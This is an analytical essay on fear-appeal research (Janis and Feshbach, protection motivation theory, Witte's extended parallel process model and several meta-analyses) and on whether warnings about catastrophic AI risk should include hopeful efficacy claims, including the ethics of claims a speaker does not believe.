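# Fear appeals, efficacy messages and the case for hopeful talk about catastrophic AI risk

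## What is the argument for adding hope to a frightening message?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to move people to a recommended action. Health campaigns use fear appeals against smoking and drink-driving. Psychologists have studied such messages since the 1950s, and they commonly advise communicators to pair the danger with efficacy, which means telling people what they can do about it and that doing it will help. This advice is most often based on the extended parallel process model (EPPM), which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. In Witte's account, people who feel threatened and see no way out try to reduce their fear instead of the danger.

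Climate campaigners took up the advice, and people who warn about artificial intelligence now repeat it. They recommend hopeful framing, which means presenting a danger together with reasons to think that people can avert it. Whether research on persuasion supports them is partly an empirical question. Speakers who are not very hopeful themselves also face an ethical question, which is whether the research could justify telling an audience that action will work when they do not think the evidence supports this.

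The AI warnings rest on two claims, which the Center for AI Safety sets out in *How to discuss AI Risks*: that many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that there is a good chance humans will not be able to control them. Estimates of the danger differ because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so they depend on disputed judgements about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control. They also concern different events. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure the campaign group PauseAI quotes in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, according to *Talking to friends and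 the public*, a guide for supporters by the campaign group ControlAI.

### Threat, efficacy and effect size

Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* (2021) explains the vocabulary using the example of icy pavements on a university campus, with ice cleats as the remedy. Threat has two parts. Severity is how bad a fall would be, and susceptibility is how likely the reader is to have one, so a student in Florida may agree that falls on ice are severe and still feel no threat. Response efficacy is whether the recommended action would reduce the danger, which here means whether cleats prevent falls. Self-efficacy is whether the person can carry out the action. A student may be sure that cleats work but be unable to afford them.

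Students can protect themselves on icy paths by wearing cleats. But if the remedy is for the university to grit the paths, and it will do so only if enough students complain, then what matters is collective efficacy, which is whether a group acting together can bring about the change it seeks. AI catastrophe is like the second case because nobody can buy something that will protect them from it.

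With all of these, perceived efficacy, which is what people believe an action does, can differ from actual efficacy, which is what it really does. A persuasive leaflet for cleats with worn-down studs would raise perceived efficacy without improving grip. Students would buy the cleats, walk out confidently and fall, and an experimenter who measured only sales would count the leaflet as a success.

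Experimenters often report such results as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose students who read the leaflet rate their intention to buy cleats at 55 out of 100 on average, students who read nothing average 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d = (55 − 50) / 20 = 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of the readers score above the non-readers' average, compared with 50 per cent if the leaflet had no effect.

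### The argument in premises

Step by step, the case for hopeful warnings about AI runs as follows.

1. A fear appeal moves people to act only if it also persuades them that action will work.
2. Warnings about AI catastrophe are fear appeals.
3. It matters greatly that people act on the risk of an AI catastrophe.
4. Therefore, people who warn about AI catastrophe should add that action will work.

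*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay by a career adviser on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument. It takes from Witte the claim that fear leads to constructive action only when perceived threat and perceived efficacy are both high. It predicts that policymakers who see AI risk as severe but doubt their regulatory tools will defer and posture. Witte's theory is about individuals who receive a message, and the essayist extends it to legislatures and agencies.

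The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in the first premise. If fear appeals have some effect without an efficacy claim, hope is an optional improvement, and the case for it depends on how much it adds. The second premise is true by definition when the speaker wants the audience to act, but it assumes that findings about smoking or cleats also hold for dangers that no individual can avert. Few people who issue such warnings would deny the third premise. Even if all three are granted, the conclusion follows only if telling an audience that action will work makes them believe it, and if there is no reason against telling them.

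The conclusion also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that speakers should add efficacy claims that the evidence supports well, and the strong form is that they should add efficacy claims even if they think the evidence does not support them. The weak form is hard to object to, since a speaker who knows of a useful action has reason to mention it whatever the psychology turns out to be. The dispute is over the strong form. The premises support it just as much, because the first one is about perceived efficacy and would be equally true of actions that achieve nothing. But the strong form also needs a moral premise, that the good of motivating people outweighs whatever is wrong or harmful about telling them something the speaker thinks is unsupported.

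A speaker who is certain that an action is useless would normally have no reason to want people to take it. Realistically, the strong form therefore applies to speakers who think an action has a small chance of working but say it has a good chance, or who want people active for some other purpose, such as building a movement for later.

Worthington draws a different lesson from the same research. Communicators, in this view, should use fear only with people who already have high efficacy or whose efficacy the message can strongly raise, and should otherwise use other tools. A health educator can easily follow that rule. Someone who wants to warn about AI but has no good remedy to offer would have to keep quiet or change the subject, even though listeners may want to know about a danger whether or not anyone can fix it.

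### One warning with four endings

Consider a short warning to the public:

"Companies are racing to build AI systems that are more capable than any human. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems stay under human control, and some leading scientists think they could cause human extinction."

It could end in any of these ways.

- Ending A makes no efficacy claim. The speaker stops there.
- Ending B makes a supported claim. "Governments have agreed to ban dangerous products before, including blinding laser weapons and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. A treaty on AI is possible, though nobody can promise one. You can ask your representative to support it."
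- Ending C goes further than the evidence allows. "Governments banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, and they will do the same with AI if enough of us ask. Write to your representative." The speaker thinks that a treaty is possible and knows of nothing to show that letters will produce one.
- Ending D is a claim that the speaker believes false. "Write to your representative. Your letter will help to bring about a treaty, and the treaty will keep AI under control." The speaker privately expects no treaty to come in time.

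Under the weak form, the speaker should use ending B. Endings C and D would be acceptable only under the strong form. Both are unsupported efficacy claims, meaning that the speaker says an action will help without believing that the evidence supports this. A listener can't identify such a claim from the wording alone, because an over-optimistic campaigner could say ending D word for word and be honestly mistaken.

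### Who gives the advice

Climate communicators have made this argument for years. In *Are we communicating climate change wrong?* (2024), a climate specialist writing for the United Nations Development Programme tells colleagues to "Add a dash of hope", because people who feel hopeless take no action. The same passage recommends saying that "we can reverse the problem". Taken literally, this is an ending C, since seas will keep rising for centuries after emissions stop. General guidance from the United Nations is more careful. It first recommends using authoritative science, then a hopeful message focused on solutions, with the conditional claim that the world can still avert the worst impacts if it acts now. *Revolutionary Hope and Optimism*, a climate messaging guide, recommends "constructive hope", which it ties to collective action, and warns against "false hope". *Hope* (2024), from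 Verified for Climate, a campaign that the UN runs with the agency Purpose, describes replacing fear with hopeful messages that leave out the overwhelming challenges.

Among AI campaigners, PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, gives this advice most openly. A 2025 preview build of its *Theory of Change* page includes the instruction "Inspire hope", on the grounds that dread "makes us not act". The live version lacks that passage but keeps the argument that countries can ban superhuman AI because they have already banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs by treaty. These precedents are fair evidence that such a treaty is possible but weak evidence that one is likely, and PauseAI itself lists the commercial and strategic incentives that make AI harder to give up. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* compares the feeling of powerlessness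 to a cancer diagnosis, then assures readers that letters and protests "have a real impact", without citing any evidence.

PauseAI has another reason to offer hope, which is not part of the four-step argument. After attacks on OpenAI head Sam Altman and his home, PauseAI wrote that people who lose faith in the democratic process can turn to violence, and it presented its "vision of hope" as an alternative to desperation. It said it believed a pause was "entirely achievable."

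The Center for AI Safety warns that speakers who offer no source of hope leave people hopeless. It suggests telling audiences that a US government institute tests major models before release and that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to government evaluations. These facts support the claim that institutions are working on the problem, but they do not establish that the work will prevent a catastrophe, and a speaker could move from the first claim to the second without noticing. ControlAI's guide asks supporters to present AI risk as "a Solvable Issue" and also to acknowledge uncertainties.

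Film-makers have made a similar argument. Daniel Kwan, a producer of the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, says in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* that he hopes people leave the theatre "with a sense of agency". The film's co-director Daniel Roher says in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that the worst thing to say is that we are powerless against big technology companies. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology stressed the danger instead when he discussed the film in Newsday, saying that humanity's only chance is collective clarity that it is heading towards an "antihuman future".

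The most heavily tested guidance comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a Washington non-profit that studies how to frame social issues. According to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers tested frames on 8,255 people in the United States between December 2022 and August 2024, using interviews, focus groups and survey experiments. The resulting brief, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026), advises communicators to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and to add that AI is not aware or conscious. The institute reports that this reassured some participants who had expected AI to "take over". A follow-up toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises advocates to frame problems as "systemic and solvable" and never as inevitable.

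FrameWorks wants public support for regulating biased systems in areas such as policing and child welfare, and it treats existential fear as a misconception that gets in the way. Its frame therefore lowers the perceived threat of catastrophe, whereas the usual approach keeps the perceived threat high and adds a message about efficacy. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI could not sincerely tell an audience that humans control it. The point about consciousness does not settle the matter either. An unofficial mirror of PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* includes the reply that AI need not be sentient to be dangerous.

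Not everyone accepts that bleak warnings need hope. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, explained in its 2024 communications strategy why it had rejected more "pragmatic" political speech. It argued that only "the full unvarnished message" would motivate the measures it seeks, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* (2025) recommends talking about jobs and children instead of extinction, which performed worst of all the themes in a message test with 1,063 respondents.

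None of these communicators advises speakers to make efficacy claims they do not believe, and several rule it out. PauseAI's strategy forbids rumours and "tactical self-censorship", and the Effective Altruism Forum essayist wants responses to be "credible without overstating control". Where the communicators overstate, as with reversing climate change, they appear to believe their claims. But their advice assumes that the speaker already believes in the remedy. They give a speaker who puts the chances of a treaty at one in fifty the same instruction to inspire hope, with little guidance on how to follow it honestly.

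## How is efficacy supposed to turn fear into action?

The advice to pair fear with efficacy grew out of a dispute about a lesson on dental hygiene. Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, divided 200 high-school students in Greenwich, Connecticut, into a control group and three groups that heard different versions of a 15-minute illustrated talk. Every version gave the same facts about tooth decay and advice on preventing it. The strong version stressed pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described the same dangers matter-of-factly, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. The students answered questionnaires a week before the talk, right after it and a week later.

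The strong talk frightened the students but did not significantly change how they looked after their teeth. The minimal talk changed habits most, and students who had heard it also held out best against contrary arguments a week later. All three groups had learned the facts equally well, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the result. Students who heard the strong talk found it more interesting than the others found theirs, and also disliked it more.

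Janis and Feshbach set out to examine a common assumption, that a tense audience is more willing to accept a reassuring recommendation. To explain why the strong talk had failed, they hypothesized that when a message arouses strong fear and its reassurances do not fully relieve it, people are motivated to ignore the threat or play it down. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that the two psychologists proposed: people stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or ward the message off by forgetting it or denying that it matters. All three talks offered the same remedy, so the experiment did not compare a warning that had a remedy with one that had none.

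Other researchers soon found the opposite. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues had more success persuading Yale seniors to get free tetanus injections with a very frightening message than with a moderate one, according to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*. In *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, Chu (1966) warned 1,204 schoolchildren about roundworms and counted how many wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted it when the talk made the harm sound greater or more likely, or the drug more effective. Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, describe some studies in which strong fear persuades best, some in which mild fear does, and some in which the result depends on other variables.

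Janis proposed in 1967 that a curve could reconcile these results. He argued that fear makes people look for a way out of danger, but also makes them more critical of the advice they hear. As fear rises from zero, the first effect grows faster, so people become more willing to follow the advice. Past some level, the second effect grows faster and their willingness falls. But nobody could say beforehand where the peak lay, so a frightening talk could be placed below the peak if it worked better than a mild one, and past the peak if it worked worse. The psychologist Stephen Sutton, who reviewed experiments from 1953 to 1980, found little evidence of a curve and strong evidence that acceptance rose with fear.

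Earlier theorists had assumed that people follow advice in order to feel less afraid. In 1970, Leventhal argued instead that a warning sets off two separate processes. In danger control, people try to reduce the danger, and in fear control, they try to reduce the feeling. A driver who hears her brakes grinding can make the noise less upsetting by turning up the radio or by taking the car to a garage, but only the garage can fix the brakes.

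If Janis and Feshbach were right, a remedy helps because it relieves tension, and almost any soothing remark might do the same. On Leventhal's account, it helps because people learn how to reduce the danger. Someone who ends a warning about AI with "clever people are working on it" offers listeners some relief but gives them nothing to do.

### Rogers's two formulas

The psychologist Ronald Rogers tried to state exactly which beliefs lead people to protect themselves. In his protection motivation theory of 1975, protection motivation, which researchers usually measure as the intention to follow the advice, was the product of three of them:

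motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

Suppose a listener rates severity, probability and efficacy from 0 to 10, and her motivation to act is the product of the three. She gives an AI catastrophe 9 for severity and 5 for probability. If she thinks writing to her representative would achieve nothing, her motivation to write is 9 × 5 × 0 = 0, and a more frightening speech cannot raise it. If a speaker persuades her to rate the letter's efficacy at 2, the product rises to 90, and each further point adds 45. For a danger she rated 2 for both severity and probability, each point of efficacy would add only 4. Under this rule, people never act without some belief in the remedy, and that belief matters most when the danger is greatest, which would strongly support hopeful warnings about extinction.

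Rogers gave up the rule because experiments did not support it. In one, reported in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (1985), Rogers told 89 undergraduates about an imaginary danger and varied its severity, its probability and the effectiveness of the response. Their intentions rose with all three, but the effects added up instead of multiplying. With addition, the listener above has a motivation of 9 + 5 + 0 = 14, and a speaker who persuades her to rate letters 2 instead of 0 raises it only to 16. Rogers accepted that people are less logical about real dangers than about hypothetical ones like this.

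By then he had already revised the theory. *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research* (Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues, 2024) quotes his 1983 statement that "The original multiplicative combination rule has been rejected." The revised version has two separate appraisals. In the threat appraisal, people add severity to their own vulnerability and subtract the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the pleasure of smoking. In the coping appraisal, they add response efficacy to self-efficacy and subtract the costs of the response, such as the craving that follows giving up. Self-efficacy was new to the theory, and *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) tested it alongside the three original beliefs.

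If beliefs simply add, a frightening message moves people even when it makes no efficacy claim, as in ending A, and the "only" in the first premise of the argument for hope is wrong. But Rogers's revision added beliefs within each appraisal, and he still expected the threat and coping appraisals to interact, so the effect of threat could depend on how well people think they can cope.

Even if threat and efficacy interact, fear may not need efficacy to motivate action. A warning could strongly affect people who trust the remedy and weakly affect those who doubt it, in which case a warning without an efficacy message would still do some good. The premise that fear works only when combined with efficacy holds only if threat has no effect, or a harmful one, on people who doubt the remedy. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, report that most tests of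 the theory in health skip the interaction between threat and coping, and that those that include it have mixed results. They also found few studies that measured avoidance or denial and then tested whether these reduced people's motivation to protect themselves.

### Witte's model, step by step

Kim Witte combined Leventhal's two processes with the beliefs Rogers described in the extended parallel process model. According to *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992), earlier theories could explain why persuasion often rises with fear, but not why some frightening messages backfire. Her model was meant to explain both. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains the model in detail, with skin cancer as one of the examples.

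A person who hears a warning about skin cancer first appraises the threat. If the disease seems minor, or a problem for other people, she stops there and does nothing. If it seems serious and likely to affect her, she becomes afraid and appraises efficacy, asking whether sunscreen works and whether she could use it properly. In this step she weighs efficacy against threat, deliberately or without noticing. As long as efficacy seems greater, danger control dominates, and she changes her attitudes, intentions or behaviour. When threat seems greater, fear control takes over, and she may refuse to think about cancer, tell herself that the warning is exaggerated, or resent it as manipulation. Witte calls the point at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point.

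Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. The model predicts three patterns as a message becomes more frightening. If people are sure of the remedy, they become steadily more willing to act. If they think nothing can help, they reject the message as soon as they perceive the threat. If they are moderately confident, they accept it up to a point and then reject it. This last pattern resembles Janis's curve, except that the peak's location depends on how much people trust the remedy.

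Witte argued that the emotion of fear leads people to reject a message rather than respond usefully to it, and that perceived threat and efficacy are beliefs with a separate role. The model does not include hope as an emotion. The nearest thing to it is perceived efficacy, but a person can have either without the other. A listener may think that a campaign would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15, and judge it well worth joining, without feeling hopeful. Another may feel very hopeful because he trusts engineers to solve the problem, and see no reason to do anything himself.

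The table gives the prediction for each combination of high and low threat and efficacy, with hazards that Witte uses as illustrations.

| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Danger control | Aviation, construction at height |
| High | Low | Fear control | Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste |
| Low | High | Little or none | Bicycles, home swimming pools |
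| Low | Low | Little or none | Saccharin, water fluoridation |

Radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, was a case of high efficacy and low perceived threat. Tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but in the 1980s most Americans thought their own homes were safe and did not test. Those who believed they had a serious problem were more likely to test. A speaker who talked only about solutions would not have addressed most people's belief that they were safe.

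Witte placed the other hazards using surveys of how ordinary people see risks. People dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and saw hazards as unknown when they were new and their harm was delayed. Witte matched dread with threat and unfamiliarity with low efficacy, but admitted that the fit was imperfect. Airline passengers, for example, are familiar with flying but can do almost nothing to make it safer once aboard. An AI catastrophe fits the descriptions of both dreaded and unknown hazards, so the model would put it beside nuclear accidents and predict fear control.

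For that combination, Witte recommends giving people something to do and warns against merely calming them. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European authorities assured the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. About 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43 per cent asked about preventing accidents and about the consequences of exposure. Because the poll didn't record what people did, it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

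The nuclear example also shows that the model fits politics awkwardly, because whether a reaction counts as danger control depends on what the speaker recommended. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as fear control. A health worker handing out condoms and a leaflet can fairly treat anger at the leaflet as a failure. But PauseAI counts protests among the actions that have an impact, and for such a group an angry crowd outside a company's offices may be the response it wanted.

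The model also implies less about ending A than campaigners tend to conclude. When a message has no information about efficacy, Witte expects people to fall back on past experience and earlier beliefs. Someone who once helped win a campaign against a local incinerator may hear the bare warning about AI and look for a group to join, while someone who has never seen a petition achieve anything may stop listening. So even if the model is right, it gives a reason to add an efficacy claim only for listeners who do not already believe in the remedy.

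### Putting numbers on an audience

Witte wanted communicators to find out which process an audience was in before they wrote anything, and proposed doing this by subtracting perceived threat from perceived efficacy. The Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, which Witte and colleagues published in 1996, uses this method. People rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 5, with three statements each on severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy. The user subtracts the total of the six threat answers from the total of the six efficacy answers. A positive result predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control.

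Here are invented scores for one listener who hears the AI warning from the previous section and considers writing to a representative. In the first column she hears ending A. In the second she hears ending C, which promises a treaty if enough people ask, and she believes it. In the third she hears no efficacy claim, but a friend convinces her that the danger is smaller than the speaker claimed.

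| | Ending A | Ending C | Ending A, danger played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Susceptibility | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Response efficacy | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Self-efficacy | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Efficacy minus threat | 19 − 25 = −6 | 26 − 25 = +1 | 19 − 18 = +1 |

After ending A, the listener's score puts her in fear control. Witte advises talking to such an audience about efficacy, since it is already frightened enough. An audience with a positive score should hear about both the threat and the remedy, so that it stays motivated. Ending C gives the listener a slightly positive score. So does her friend, although the listener thinks letters are no more useful than before.

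Her self-efficacy is high throughout, because anyone can write a letter. Since the scale adds the two kinds of efficacy, confidence that one can do something can make up for a belief that doing it is pointless. A person who rates writing a letter as low as possible for usefulness (3) and as high as possible for ease (15) has an efficacy total of 18. If her threat total is 17, the scale predicts that she will write. Rogers's original multiplication had other failings, but it would not have produced this result.

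The scores can also mislead, because they are informative only for people who already feel threatened. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and letters are extremely effective could get the highest possible score, 30 − 6 = +24, though the model predicts that she will do nothing.

Points of threat and points of efficacy also measure different things, so there is no particular reason for the dividing line between fear and action to fall at zero. In two pilot studies on AIDS, Witte dealt with this by standardising the answers, expressing each person's threat and efficacy as distances from the group's average. This makes the scales comparable, but it also fixes the average score at zero in any group. The students accordingly split into groups of similar size, 20 and 19 in the first study and 78 and 67 in the second. If every student had become more confident in condoms by the same amount, nobody's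 score would have changed.

In the first pilot, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes towards using condoms than students with negative scores. They also had stronger intentions to use condoms, but that difference was not statistically significant. Witte called the findings preliminary. They are also correlational, since the students were grouped by the beliefs they held after reading the message, and people who like condoms for other reasons may be more inclined to believe that they work.

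Fear control is even harder to measure because, as Witte points out, people who avoid a threat defensively don't know they are doing it. The second pilot therefore asked students, among other things, whether the message was "overblown", "exaggerated" or "distorted", and treated agreement as a sign of rejection. These answers don't distinguish someone who is frightened and in denial from someone who has calmly considered the message and thinks it is wrong. The difference may not have mattered much for AIDS in the 1990s, but many informed people think warnings of human extinction from AI are exaggerated, and a researcher using these questions would record their disagreement as a symptom of fear.

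### A rival model and Popova's critique

The psychologists Natascha de Hoog, Wolfgang Stroebe and John de Wit developed a stage model that makes a different prediction about frightened people. In this model too, people first appraise the threat and then the ways to cope with it. People who feel vulnerable to a severe danger become defensive, and at first they look for flaws in the evidence that they are at risk. If they cannot find any, the same defensiveness leads them to look for reasons to think the remedy works, because they want to be safe.

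Under Witte's model, a frightened audience that hears a weak case for the remedy should turn to fear control. Under the stage model, it should be inclined to accept the remedy anyway. An experimenter could test which model is right by frightening everyone equally, giving half the audience strong arguments for the recommended action and the other half weak ones, and measuring how much the strength of the arguments mattered. If the stage model is right, a speaker still has to recommend something but doesn't have to work hard to prove that it will succeed. The speaker also has more reason to be careful, because people who badly want a remedy to work are poor judges of whether it does.

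In 2012 the communication researcher Lucy Popova reviewed the evidence for each of the twelve propositions in Witte's model. She found that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them, and that none had received unequivocal support. She thought the model's concepts were well developed, but that experimenters had measured some of them inconsistently. She also questioned several of its assumptions, including that the components add together, that there are thresholds, and that the audience's state before the message can be disregarded.

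The threshold makes the model hard to test. Witte accepted that it probably varies with the topic, the population and the individual. If a frightening message with a remedy fails, a defender can say that efficacy was still too low. If a frightening message without a remedy succeeds, the defender can say that the audience must already have believed in one. Janis's curve had the same weakness. Experimenters can avoid the problem by measuring the audience's beliefs and stating in advance where they expect the threshold to be, but Popova's findings suggest that few had managed a clean test.

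Mixed evidence does not refute the model, and its simplest prediction, that threat does more for people who believe in the remedy, could be right even if the details are wrong. But the model's popularity is not evidence that a warning without hope will backfire. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, and from the effect sizes researchers found when they pooled those experiments.

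### Perceived efficacy and the truth

All these theories concern perceived efficacy. Neither Rogers nor Witte requires a person's belief in efficacy to be true, and some of the experiments relied on this. Maddux and Rogers gave 153 undergraduate smokers bogus educational essays that differed in how effective they made quitting sound at reducing the risk.

The term "danger control" describes what a person is trying to do, whether or not it works. Someone who writes to a representative because she believes the letter will bring about a treaty is in danger control, even if nobody reads it. A person is in fear control if she correctly concludes that she can do nothing about a danger and stops thinking about it.

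Witte's model therefore predicts that ending D, which the speaker believes is false, will motivate listeners as much as ending B if they find it equally convincing. The model does not predict whether their actions will reduce the danger.

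## Do threat messages work only when paired with efficacy?

The word "only" in the first premise of the argument for hope comes from the research literature. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) wrote that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" efficacy messages. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many experiments, usually giving larger experiments more weight. Several meta-analyses are relevant to this claim, and their results do not agree.

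The "only" in this question is justified if frightening messages without efficacy do nothing or backfire, but not if they merely do less. Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Behaviour changed most after messages that combined strong fear with high efficacy, and people were most defensive after those that combined strong fear with low efficacy. These results rank the combinations against one another, but they don't show whether people who heard a frightening message with low efficacy did more or less than people who heard no warning.

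Efficacy statements had modest effects of their own. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) converted Witte and Allen's figures into the effect size d. The effect on behaviour was d = 0.26 for response-efficacy statements (12 studies) and d = 0.25 for self-efficacy statements (11 studies). The effects on intentions were somewhat larger.

### Warnings that leave efficacy out

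The largest collection of experiments suggests that warnings without efficacy statements still work, but less well. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined experiments in which one group received a message meant to frighten them, another received a milder message, a neutral one or nothing, and the experimenters measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Of 430 reports, 127 qualified, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.35.

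Tannenbaum and colleagues then compared messages with and without a statement about response efficacy, self-efficacy or both. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples with such a statement (interval 0.31 to 0.55) and 0.21 in the 154 without one (interval 0.13 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, about 67 per cent of people who received a warning with an efficacy statement would score above the comparison group's average, compared with about 58 per cent for a warning without one and 50 per cent for a message with no effect. Taken at face value, these results contradict the claim that threat messages work only when paired with efficacy.

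Even so, 0.21 is probably too high an estimate for ending A, the AI warning that stops after describing the danger. An anti-smoking film may say nothing about the benefits of quitting, but smokers already know that quitting would be good for them. Many of the experiments concerned actions with similarly familiar benefits, such as wearing a bicycle helmet or using a condom. Few people already believe that writing to a representative will make AI safer, so leaving out efficacy weakens a warning about AI more than a warning about smoking.

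The averages of 0.43 and 0.21 also come from different experiments, which differed in more than their efficacy statements. Messages that asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, averaged 0.43 as well, and messages that asked for repeated action, such as regular exercise, averaged 0.21. If experimenters included efficacy statements more often when they asked for one-time actions, some of the apparent benefit of efficacy statements may come from asking for something easier. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that such comparisons are correlational.

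They also tested whether a message can be too frightening, using the 21 samples in which experimenters compared at least three levels of fear. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), but the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a fairly large effect in either direction is still possible.

### Experiments that cross threat with efficacy

A cleaner test needs four groups. In an experiment on AI, two groups would read a mild description of the danger and two a frightening one. Within each pair, one group would read that letters to representatives are likely to help and the other that they are not. This full factorial design lets psychologists test whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy, which is called an interaction.

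Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. They found just six, despite decades of research. A more threatening message changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Higher efficacy changed behaviour when the threat was high (d = 0.71) but had no significant effect when the threat was low.

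This is the best evidence that threat messages work only when paired with efficacy messages. It also counts against talking about solutions alone, since efficacy messages did little for people who had not heard that the danger was serious.

An effect that is not significant may still differ from zero, and here at least one of the two probably does. Suppose we start with the group that had low threat and low efficacy and move to the group that had both high. The total change should be the same whether we raise efficacy first or threat first:

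(effect of efficacy at low threat) + 0.31 = (effect of threat at low efficacy) + 0.71

So the effect of efficacy at low threat should be about 0.40 larger than the effect of threat at low efficacy. This figure is approximate because a meta-analysis averages each effect separately. But it suggests that efficacy helped somewhat even when threat was low, or threat did some harm when efficacy was low, or both. It is hard to tell which from six experiments, and only harm from threat would count as backfiring.

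Other analyses give mixed support. De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, who developed the stage model, looked for an interaction between threat and response efficacy in a 2007 meta-analysis. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the effects were between 0.09 and 0.14, and none was significant.

Bigsby and Albarracín also did a smaller analysis of 19 comparisons from experiments that varied both fear and efficacy, looking only at the 2,166 people who received the frightening versions. Those whose message supported the remedy had stronger intentions or did more than those whose message doubted it or left it out (d = 0.79). This is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. So what a frightening message says about the remedy appears to matter a good deal.

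### Why the analyses disagree

The table compares the four main analyses.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Size | Outcomes | Main result on efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Weak and strong fear appeals | 8 to 24 studies for each efficacy result | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | Most behaviour change with strong fear and high efficacy |
| Peters and colleagues | Threat fully crossed with efficacy | 6 studies | Behaviour | Threat has an effect only when efficacy is high (0.31) |
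| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeal against a milder message, a neutral one or none | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The same, if the report described what the message said about efficacy | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions, behaviour | 0.35 with a positive response-efficacy statement, 0.18 without |

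One difference is that Peters and colleagues looked only at behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whatever outcomes each experiment had measured. Fear appeals do seem to affect behaviour overall. Tannenbaum's dissertation, also called *Appealing to Fear* (2015), gives average effects of 0.27 on behaviour, 0.31 on intentions and 0.23 on attitudes. But these averages combine messages with and without efficacy statements.

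Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect size for every sample, including 33 in which experimenters measured only behaviour. The simple average is 0.41 for the 11 with an efficacy statement and 0.02 for the 22 without. This calculation is crude because it gives a sample of 22 people as much weight as one of 1,425. The results without an efficacy statement also vary so much that their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.29. Still, it is a reason not to tell campaigners that warnings alone change what people do. The figure of 0.21 comes mostly from samples in which experimenters measured attitudes or intentions.

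A lack of efficacy also means different things across the analyses. In factorial experiments, researchers often create low efficacy by casting doubt on the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín cite Smerecnik and Ruiter, who told some participants that they could catch HIV even while using a condom, and Smalec and Klingle, who told some participants in a bulimia study that it would probably be "pretty difficult" to admit the problem to a stranger. An equivalent AI warning would end with "and writing to your representative probably won't help", whereas Ending A doesn't mention letters.

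Tannenbaum and colleagues list 13 pairs of results, each from a single experiment, in which one result is for low efficacy or no efficacy message and the other is for high efficacy or an added message. The simple average effect of fear in these pairs is 0.13 for the weaker versions and 0.77 for the stronger ones. Without one small experiment on exercise, the 0.13 would fall to 0.03. So when experimenters vary efficacy within a study, fear has very little effect in the weaker version, much as Peters and colleagues found.

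Bigsby and Albarracín got a different result when they separated messages that cast doubt on the remedy from messages that did not say whether it worked. The messages that cast doubt averaged 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the others. Only 17 comparisons involved messages that cast doubt, and Bigsby and Albarracín interpret them cautiously. They suggest that any mention of efficacy may prompt people to think about what they could do, or that experimenters may have written their frightening messages more persuasively than their control messages.

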